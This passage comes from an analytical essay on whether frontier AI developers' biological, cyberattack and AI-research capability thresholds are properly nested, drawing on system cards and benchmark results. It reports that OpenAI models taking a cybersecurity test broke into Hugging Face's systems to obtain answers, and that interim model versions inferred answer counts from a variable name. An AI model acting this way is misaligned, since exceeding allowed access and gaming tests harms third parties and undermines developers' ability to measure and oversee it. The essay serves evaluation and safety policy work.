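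Anthropic also ran the model five times without a human, and it averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists' training therefore made little visible difference to the written result. This suggests that a novice could get a protocol of similar quality just by asking the model, though it would contain several critical failures and the novice would be less likely to notice them.

For CB-2, Anthropic ran the *catastrophic biology scenario trial*. Ten biologists of the same kind had up to 16 hours to produce a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent, using Mythos Preview and web search. Several outside experts graded each plan. The result would have been notable if graders had judged even one plan credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps,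 and the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws.

The two trials hold the user roughly constant and change the novelty of the task, so they form a cleaner progression than the descriptors do. But neither trial included the novices that CB-1 describes. If biologists with PhDs can't produce a workable protocol with a model's help, novices probably can't either, so the first trial could provide evidence against CB-1. A success would have been much weaker evidence for CB-1, because the biologists might have supplied whatever novices lack.

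The table covers most of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview. It omits a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. That test gave mixed results, and Anthropic now plans to retire it.

| Evidence | Level | Mark that Anthropic set | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | CB-1 | Median of at least 2 | Reached: 2 |
| Virology protocol trial | CB-1 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | Missed: 4.3 |
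| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | Reached: 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | At least 0.221, the expert average | Reached: 0.574 |
| Expert ratings | CB-2 | A third of experts give a 4 | Missed: none |
| Catastrophic scenario trial | CB-2 | One credible, substantially improved plan | Missed: none |
| Biological sequence modelling and design | CB-2 | Above 75% of human participants; above the best of them | Reached the first mark, missed the second |

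Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1 but applied the safeguards for it, and concluded that the model did not pass CB-2. This difference comes from the expert ratings, the automated tests and Anthropic's choice to be cautious about the lower level. The two trials do not explain it, because the model fell short in both.

Mythos Preview also reached one of the CB-2 marks while missing one of the CB-1 marks. In the sequence test, its average performance placed it in the top quarter of 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning and biology who had earlier attempted the same task. These results show that a model can be very good at a technical part of biological design and still not help trained biologists write a workable protocol. They do not show that the levels are out of order, because Anthropic regards the sequence test as an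 early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and determined that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way.

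Anthropic expressed varying confidence in the CB-1 finding. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed assessment, it wrote that full confidence was difficult, that it had conservatively treated weaker models as having these capabilities, and that the results supported the view that this model may cross the threshold. These statements all lead to the same safeguards, but only the first places the model above the threshold. The difference matters when studying whether the levels are nested, because a model that a company treats as CB-1 out of caution has not been confirmed to help novices.

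The evidence for the lower level had also become narrower. For known biological weapons, Anthropic lists only automated tests and two exercises that it also uses for novel ones. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks, and 0.58 on an updated version of the questions with images, close to earlier models. Biology experts again gave a median rating of 2. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

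Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests for CB-2. One of its eight attempts at the sequence prediction task beat the best human participant. In a newer test, it predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, and did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model. The case that the model had not reached CB-2 therefore rested mainly on what people observed when they worked with it. They found that it rarely had new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and did not account for limits such as laboratory space and staff.

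Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2. They objected that the finding depended on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They also suspected that the sequence task underestimated the model, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources. They criticised Anthropic for not reporting any independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although it had given outside evaluators access to assess other risks.

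With three raters, replacing one person can change the result. Under Anthropic's rule, expert ratings alone can signal CB-2 only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4. All three chemistry experts would have to do so, and one had given a 0. In a small panel, the rule makes false alarms unlikely but real capabilities easy to miss. More experts would reduce this problem, though they could still share a misunderstanding of what it means to substitute for a specialist.

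Anthropic based its safeguards on more than the CB-2 finding. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on research biology as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company had launched the general-use version of Mythos 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic thus took some of the precautions before a model had reached the level. This reduces the harm from a mistaken finding, but it also means that readers can no longer tell from the safeguards which level a model has reached.

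### Troubleshooting for High, design for Critical

OpenAI tests different abilities for its High and Critical levels. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) sets out the company's hypothesis that novices who want to make known threats mainly lack laboratory skills, especially *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. The tests for High therefore require a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. For Critical, the card lists creative ideas and the design of novel pathogens among the main bottlenecks, so the tests require a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments related to biological design.

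| Test for High | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. On that basis, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds; without the adjustment, it would have exceeded only two. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, and says studies of people working in laboratories may eventually change its conclusion.

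Astra missed all four thresholds for Critical. It came closest on the protein test that OpenAI had kept from earlier models, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A simple use of a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on the same test. OpenAI found it difficult to set thresholds for the three new tests and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests concern design, so none directly measures whether a model could complete the full process without people, which is the second route to Critical.

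As expected, the lower level, High, has been reached and the upper level, Critical, has not. This is limited evidence that the levels are ordered, because the tests for the two levels measure different things. A specialised design model could exceed the thresholds for Critical but do badly at spotting a laboratory error, in which case OpenAI's tests would classify it as Critical but not High.

Biological abilities do not all improve together, even in OpenAI's general-purpose models. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a task in which models reproduce biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69%. On another SecureBio test, Astra scored lower, with 61.6% to Sol's 67.6%. Some design tests have also been unreliable. On one that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored zero and Sol 7.6%, and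 some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers to each question from a variable's name.

OpenAI's models have been in the middle band, High, for a long time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company had decided to treat that model's reasoning version as High, as it had ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The High rating therefore served as an early warning, but it has not since shown how much closer each new model is to Critical.

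### Whether a substitute for specialists could guide a novice

A defender of the current levels could reply that a model able to replace one of the world's leading specialists could surely guide a novice through something that others have already done. Specialists know the standard methods of their field as well as its latest research. If so, every general-purpose model at the upper level would also reach the lower one, even if the descriptors do not require it.

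Anthropic's Mythos Preview assessment supports part of this reply. It treats the ability to combine published information and give the guidance of a typical expert as necessary for CB-1, and uses the standard of a top research team for CB-2. Several of Anthropic's experts independently found that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to recognise mistakes outside their own field.

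A planning exercise for Mythos 5.1 gives stronger support. Two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to develop a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. However, the generalists had PhDs and help from language-model experts, and the teams produced only written plans.

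Other evidence from the same model points the other way. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Members of Anthropic's STEM fellowship, who took part as non-experts in weapons, found they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions. The same answer from such a model is therefore more useful to an expert than to a novice.

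The study by Gupta and colleagues also counts against the reply. Its participants had little relevant training, and in most domains expert-level instruction from the model did not make them much better at the task.

Tacit skill is a further obstacle. A well-resourced team already has people who can carry out delicate laboratory work, so a model can satisfy CB-2 by supplying the missing ideas and judgement. A novice also needs help with the physical work, including noticing small signs that something is going wrong. A model could help by examining photographs or suggesting what to try next, and OpenAI's troubleshooting tests measure some of this. But those tests use written questions, and the protocol trial also ended with a document. Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

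The reply is still plausible for general-purpose models, mainly because CB-1 has a low threshold. A model without the weaknesses in judgement and calibration that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 would also make fewer errors that novices fail to catch. It would probably give someone with a science degree significant help, even if that person still failed in the laboratory. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's High level, which requires that the novice be able to create the threat, and weaker still for specialised design models that produce no explanations in ordinary language.

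No developer has yet reported a general-purpose model at the upper level of any of these pairs, so the reply has not been tested directly. A developer could test it sooner with a specialised biological model, by giving the model to novices attempting an established, harmless laboratory procedure and to experts attempting a new one, and seeing whether it helps only the experts.

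## Cyberattack: the first model to move from High to Critical

Cybersecurity is the only domain in which a developer has publicly rated models both below and above an upper threshold. OpenAI treated a series of models as High from February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. Outsiders can therefore compare models in the middle and top bands and check whether the published evidence explains the difference.

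The descriptors use a few technical terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way to use it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about yet, so they haven't fixed it. *Hardened* software has extra protections, so an attacker who finds one flaw often needs others to gain control.

### The descriptors phrase by phrase

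OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach each level. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole attacks on targets that are "reasonably hardened", or by automating the work of finding and using "operationally relevant" flaws. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

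| Attribute | High | Critical | From High to Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's defences | Reasonably hardened (first alternative only) | Hardened | Rises |
| Novelty | Not stated | Zero-days, or novel strategies | Rises |
| Number of systems | Not stated | Many (first alternative only) | Rises for one alternative |
| Seriousness of the flaws | Operationally relevant | All severity levels | Not on one scale |
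| Human involvement | "Automating" | None, or only a goal | Nearly the same |
| User | Not stated | Not stated | The same |

The two levels describe only one attribute on the same scale, the target's defences, and those descriptions differ by the word "reasonably". Novelty first appears at Critical, but a High model may also find zero-days, since a model that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities will presumably find some that nobody knew about. Critical adds the requirement that the model find them in many well-defended systems and turn them into working exploits.

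"Operationally relevant" describes whether an attacker can use a flaw against a chosen target, while "all severity levels" refers to how much damage a flaw allows. A moderate flaw in software that every hospital runs could be more useful to an attacker than a severe one in software that hardly anyone uses.

The required autonomy barely changes from High to Critical. A model that automates a whole operation already leaves little for people to do, so "without human intervention" adds something only if "automating" includes operations in which a person approves steps or picks targets.

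Neither descriptor mentions the user's skill, so the cyber levels avoid the main fault in OpenAI's biological levels, where the user changes from a novice to an expert. A model that meets either Critical alternative plausibly also meets High. If it can exploit zero-days in many critical systems without help, it has automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter to attackers. If it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, it should be able to carry out ordinary attacks on less defended ones.

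One gap remains, because High is about scale and the second Critical alternative is not. A model that needed a month and a million dollars of computing for each attack might be Critical without removing any bottleneck to larger operations. But OpenAI's descriptor treats automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, so on the most natural reading this model would also be High. As written, the two cyberattack levels are much closer to nested than the two biological levels.

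### Seven months in the middle band

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High |
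| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High, below Critical |
| 7 August | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, below Critical |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for putting Sol in the middle band. For the lower threshold, OpenAI used security puzzles it had chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%, and all three GPT-5.6 models passed the mark for High.

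The UK AI Security Institute also tested Sol on simulated company networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, but never finished an attack on a second network with more protections. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it had access to them. This does not establish that Sol met the first alternative for High, which concerns "reasonably hardened" targets. Sol's results better fit the second alternative, which concerns finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

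To rule out Critical, OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, an open-ended test in which a model looks for new flaws in widely used, hardened software. Over several days, Sol found credible flaws and developed parts of exploits, but never completed one. OpenAI attributed this failure mostly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads deserved more work. It described the runs as "supervised and redirected over time", so a lack of guidance does not explain the failure.

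OpenAI concluded that Terra and Luna were below Critical because Sol was below Critical and the two smaller models were weaker than Sol on easier tests such as the puzzles. It did not base this finding on separate VulnLMP results. The inference depends on capabilities rising together. It is fairly safe within a single family of models, where the smaller ones are unlikely to have an ability that the largest lacks, but it would be much riskier for a model trained specifically to attack software.

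By the time OpenAI published Astra's results, it had retired both tests for High because they were saturated, and had replaced VulnLMP, the test on which Sol had fallen short of Critical. As a result, no published test with a stated pass mark for either level covers both Sol and Astra. Astra's Critical rating implies High capability only if the levels are nested. Even without that assumption, a model that outperformed Sol so widely would almost certainly have passed the old tests for High.

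### What each test of Astra can separate

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the test cannot distinguish a model that finds zero-days from one that only exploits flaws other people have found. In July, OpenAI had listed ExploitBench as informational, with no mark for High or Critical.

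OpenAI believes that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities may also have inflated its score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

OpenAI responded by building an internal set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and produced far less text. Memory is unlikely to explain this, but the test covers only one piece of software and one severity rating. The most relevant result was that Astra incidentally found and used two zero-days outside the set.

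The expert-led tests come closest to the Critical descriptor. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results. They were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the version it had attacked lacked some protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

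These two tests cover unknown flaws, hardened targets and autonomy together. A strict reader might count the request to switch browser versions as human intervention, but the specialists were correcting the target, not helping Astra reach it. Having only two targets is a larger limitation.

Astra and Sol both have results on several other tests. Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test with 22 targets that resemble components of the company's own systems. All but one of the flaws involved are zero-days. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

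| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, targets exploited | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, hardest category | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench, challenges solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra scores higher wherever the two models differ, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that OpenAI put the models in the right order, but weaker evidence about where the Critical threshold lies, because OpenAI did not publish a Critical cutoff score for any of these tests. A threshold anywhere from just above Sol to just below Astra would fit the results.

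The Irregular results also make it less clear what "hardened" means. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's specialists saw Astra defeat hardened software. The two groups used different targets and set-ups, which may explain the disagreement, or "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than OpenAI's. If Critical required success against what Irregular calls fully hardened targets, Irregular's tests alone would leave Astra at High.

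### "Many" systems and "all severity levels"

OpenAI paraphrased the descriptor when it announced the rating. It wrote that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, used almost the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

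The paraphrase is easier to satisfy than the descriptor because it omits "all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be critical. "Without a person guiding each step" also allows more human involvement than "without human intervention", since a person could guide some of the steps.

At the time of the rating, the evidence for "many" was one browser, one operating system, the two zero-days in V8 and any results reviewers chose to count from Sandbox Bench and Irregular. Ten components and several kinds of consumer and business software could reasonably count as many. But the components in Sandbox Bench are only a first layer of defence, and OpenAI does not rely on them for its security. The count falls to two if it includes only fully autonomous attacks on complete, hardened products.

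Whether a browser counts as a critical system depends on the definition. OpenAI's framework associates the Critical level with attacks on military and industrial systems and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A browser is none of these, although people do a lot of sensitive work in browsers.

"All severity levels" makes more sense if it means that the model's ability extends to even the most severe flaws. Taken literally, the phrase would disqualify a model that could find only the most serious flaws because it could not also find trivial ones. OpenAI seems to use the first reading, because it ruled out Critical for Sol on the grounds that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. On that reading, Astra's full compromise of a browser is strong evidence that it meets the requirement, and the lack of published results for minor flaws does not matter.

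OpenAI has a good argument for not waiting until Astra had broken into more targets. The descriptor concerns what a model can do, which tests tend to understate. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily attacked and carefully defended software, so a model that breaks into one of each within days, with no expert advice, can probably break into others. If OpenAI had delayed the rating until Astra had defeated twenty products, it would have been developing a possibly Critical model under weaker precautions.

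OpenAI could also have based the rating on the descriptor's second alternative, which requires neither many systems nor any level of severity. The expert-led tests gave Astra a high-level goal and a hardened target, as that alternative requires. It is less clear that breaking into a single program counts as a novel *strategy* for a cyberattack, since the word suggests a campaign with several stages. OpenAI did not specify which alternative Astra met, but its paraphrase matches the first, which has less published evidence to support it.

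More evidence on numbers came in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the model flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, of which OpenAI reproduced 1,726. The model helped develop working exploits for 948 of the flaws. CNA adds that 588 of these were previously unknown and that OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers.

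The model found many flaws, but they come from only two products. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports a stronger sign of breadth, a 95% success rate on tasks against business software, including GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. The November results are weaker evidence of autonomy because researchers worked with the model to an unstated extent. The expert-led tests of Astra are still the best published evidence of autonomy.

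### GPT-5.6-Cyber as a hard case

Three days after OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it released a specialised version of Sol and rated it High. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists what the company had found with this model, GPT-5.6-Cyber:

- two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to get past one of its protections;
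- at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, some of which formed a chain that gave an ordinary app greater control;
- three critical flaws in a popular database, one of which could let an attacker run code remotely;
- more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater control.

A reader comparing this list with the Critical descriptor could easily conclude that GPT-5.6-Cyber met it. The flaws were serious, they affected four kinds of widely used software, and at least some were zero-days. The descriptor's wording could still keep the model at High, because finding a flaw is not the same as developing a working exploit, and because OpenAI's researchers used the model as a tool, so it may not have worked alone. OpenAI mentions neither reason, and says only that the model had improved on some tasks it was directly trained for, "but not sufficiently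 to reach our Critical threshold". It promised to publish a system card later.

The models' ranking also depends on which benchmark OpenAI uses. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. On ExploitBench, Sol did better under the standard step limit, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Specialised training had improved some skills but not all of them.

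ExploitGym does separate the specialised High and Critical models. GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High, scored 32.1%, and GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, scored 48.5%. Even the stronger model fails about half the tasks, so the benchmark can also measure improvement in later models. But ExploitGym gives models the vulnerabilities, so it cannot test whether they can find zero-days, and OpenAI has not set a score on it that would count as Critical.

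The comparison with November therefore casts doubt on how clearly the descriptors separate the two levels. GPT-6 Cyber found more flaws than GPT-5.6-Cyber and led to more exploits, but the published accounts describe similar achievements, in which researchers used a model to find serious, unknown flaws in major software. OpenAI may well have put the two models in the right bands, since GPT-6 Cyber outperformed even Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, though an outside reviewer with only the two lists of flaws and the two descriptors would have trouble telling which model belonged in which band. Running the expert-led tests on GPT-5.6-Cyber, with the same targets and the same ban on advice, would show whether it differs from Astra in kind or only in speed.

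### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype took part, both with a reduced tendency to refuse. OpenAI later reported that the prototype was the primary driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The incident shows that a model rated High can take part in an intrusion that uses previously unknown flaws in real systems, without a person choosing the target. But Sol might not have been able to do this alone, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI rated it too low.

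Whether the incident met the Critical description is debatable. Fortune (2026) quoted the view that it did on a plain reading, but reported that vague wording, such as "of all severity levels", could leave room for dispute. The prototype would be the better test of the boundary, but OpenAI has not published a rating for it. The company deactivated the prototype after the incident and later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

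The incident also exposed a gap in the descriptors, which concern what "a model" or "the model" can do. If two models, each below Critical, could together carry out an attack that fits the Critical description, neither would trigger the Critical level. OpenAI could close this gap by rating models as one system whenever it lets them work together.

### One cyber threshold, or none

Google DeepMind has a critical level for cyberattack but no tracked level below it, so it has only one boundary to locate and no levels to put in order. Its alert thresholds can provide some of the early warning that OpenAI got from High. But a single threshold would separate Sol from Astra only if it fell between them. If it were below both, both models would be critical, and Google would have no higher level to record how much more Astra can do.

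The table of capability thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy has no entry for cyberattack. The company nonetheless withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, largely because of its cybersecurity skills, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic said its scaling policy did not require this decision.

Anthropic's reason was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. OpenAI reported very similar capabilities in Astra almost five months later. So although Astra is the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, it may not have been the first from any company to fit the description.

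Anthropic's decision was at least as cautious as a threshold would have required, and the company did not have to argue about what "many" or "hardened" means. But outsiders had no descriptor to check the decision against. When Anthropic releases a later model with similar skills, outsiders can examine its safeguards but cannot tell whether the company has changed its view of how much capability is too much.

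## AI research and autonomy: from assistant to self-improvement

The lowest and highest cyber levels both describe attacking computer systems, but the levels for AI research switch from one measure to another. Developers mostly define the lower levels by comparing a model to a member of staff, and often define the upper levels by how fast a whole company's models improve. A reviewer can't compare these measures directly, so checking the order of the levels requires some way to convert one into the other.

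| Developer | Level | What it requires | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | An impact equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Staff |
| OpenAI | Critical, first alternative | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Skill |
| OpenAI | Critical, second alternative | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Calendar time |
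| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work | One job |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-5 | Two years of average progress in one year | Rate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Single threshold, first alternative | Models that could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Staff and cost |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Single threshold, second alternative | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Rate |
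| Google | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate |
| Google | Automation | Full automation of any team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Staff and cost |

### An assistant for everyone, or five times the speed

OpenAI's High and Critical levels pass the nesting check fairly easily, despite their mixed units. A superhuman research scientist could presumably do a mid-career engineer's work, so the first route to Critical implies High unless the agent is too expensive for most researchers to use. Even then, High only requires an impact equivalent to giving each researcher one assistant, and a handful of superhuman scientists might have that. The second route also implies High, because one extra engineer per researcher would speed up a company by far less than a factor of five. The levels are also distinct, since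 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026 without rating it Critical.

OpenAI could confirm that it had reached Critical by the second route only after several months of faster progress. Its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. After three months at the faster pace, OpenAI's models would have advanced as far as 15 months of work would have taken them at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this route the lagging indicator and the superhuman agent the leading one, but it gives no test for "superhuman", so the leading indicator is vague.

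### How Anthropic's two levels became one

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. Under the 2025 policy, a model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate *effective scaling*, which combines growth in the computing power used for training with better methods. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were worth 3-fold. Multiplied together, these are about 35-fold a year. Because growth compounds, two years of progress in one year means 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

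This wording does not require a model at the upper level to meet the lower one. A model that only wrote faster code for AI chips might speed up scaling dramatically and still be unable to do a junior researcher's work. The upper level was also defined by the "world's most capable model", whoever had built it, so a rival's breakthrough could have satisfied the definition while Anthropic's own models were below the lower level.

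Anthropic planned to rule out both levels with one easier test of whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fails this test is very unlikely to be able to do a researcher's whole job. But a model that specializes in chip code might fail it and still reach the upper level, so the test is less reliable for ruling out that level.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the two thresholds with one in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The threshold no longer refers to a junior researcher, and both alternatives describe something near the top of the old range. Anthropic writes that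 it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions.

Anthropic has already had to clarify the speed test twice. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling progress in the models' overall capabilities.

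In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic settled a harder case by deciding that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in AI progress. For example, if discoveries became harder and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools restored that old pace, the tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them, yet an outside observer would see no change. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

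### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Anthropic's current policy illustrates the speed test with rounder numbers than the 2025 version. If computing power triples in a year and better algorithms contribute another tripling, effective scaling is 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, making effective scaling 81-fold (9 × 9).

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers have to make discoveries three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

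Making discoveries three times as fast takes much more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If only labour increases, by a factor of *L*, discoveries speed up by √*L*, so tripling their pace takes nine times the labour. Combining this with Anthropic's example gives

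overall speed = (1 + √*L*) / 2,

where 1 is the normal speed. The formula provides a rough common scale for the published levels.

| Labour, compared with no AI help | Speed of discoveries | Overall speed | Nearest published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | OpenAI High, if an assistant each doubles labour |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | Anthropic's speed test |
| 81 times | 9 times | 5 times | OpenAI Critical, second alternative |

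These figures depend heavily on the model. If labour accounted for 70% of the pace of discoveries instead of half, Anthropic's speed test would require about 5 times the labour and OpenAI's Critical level about 23 times. The first row is probably generous, since two people rarely get twice as much done as one. But under either assumption, the band between an assistant for everyone and fivefold speed is very wide, and Anthropic's speed test falls inside it. So an AI model that Anthropic considered past its only threshold could still be in OpenAI's middle band.

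Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that, after several months of doubled progress, AI must be making researchers about ten times as fast. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling headcount or individual output.

Output can also grow much faster than useful labour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise an analysis by Thomas Kwa, who argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. On the common scale, twice the labour makes overall progress only about 20% faster, a much smaller gain than the eightfold increase in code. The true effect could be larger, since Kwa's figure is a minimum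 and covers only coding agents.

### Replacing the staff without going faster

A model could meet either of Anthropic's two alternatives, the substitution test or the speed test, without meeting the other. Suppose models could do everything Anthropic's researchers do, at five times the cost. If the company replaced its staff one for one, it would pay five times as much for the same work, and progress would not speed up. To double progress, it would need about nine times the labour, at 45 times the old payroll, and enough chips to run both the models and their experiments. Models that meet the substitution test would also meet the speed test only if they were cheap enough to run in large numbers or much faster than people.

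In the opposite case, people keep their jobs but AI helps them finish in a day what used to take more than a week. When Anthropic considered this in its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, it thought a dramatic acceleration would probably require either models that could replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised skills that its staff would readily notice. A month later, METR (2026) objected that similar reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's data from later that year supported the objection.

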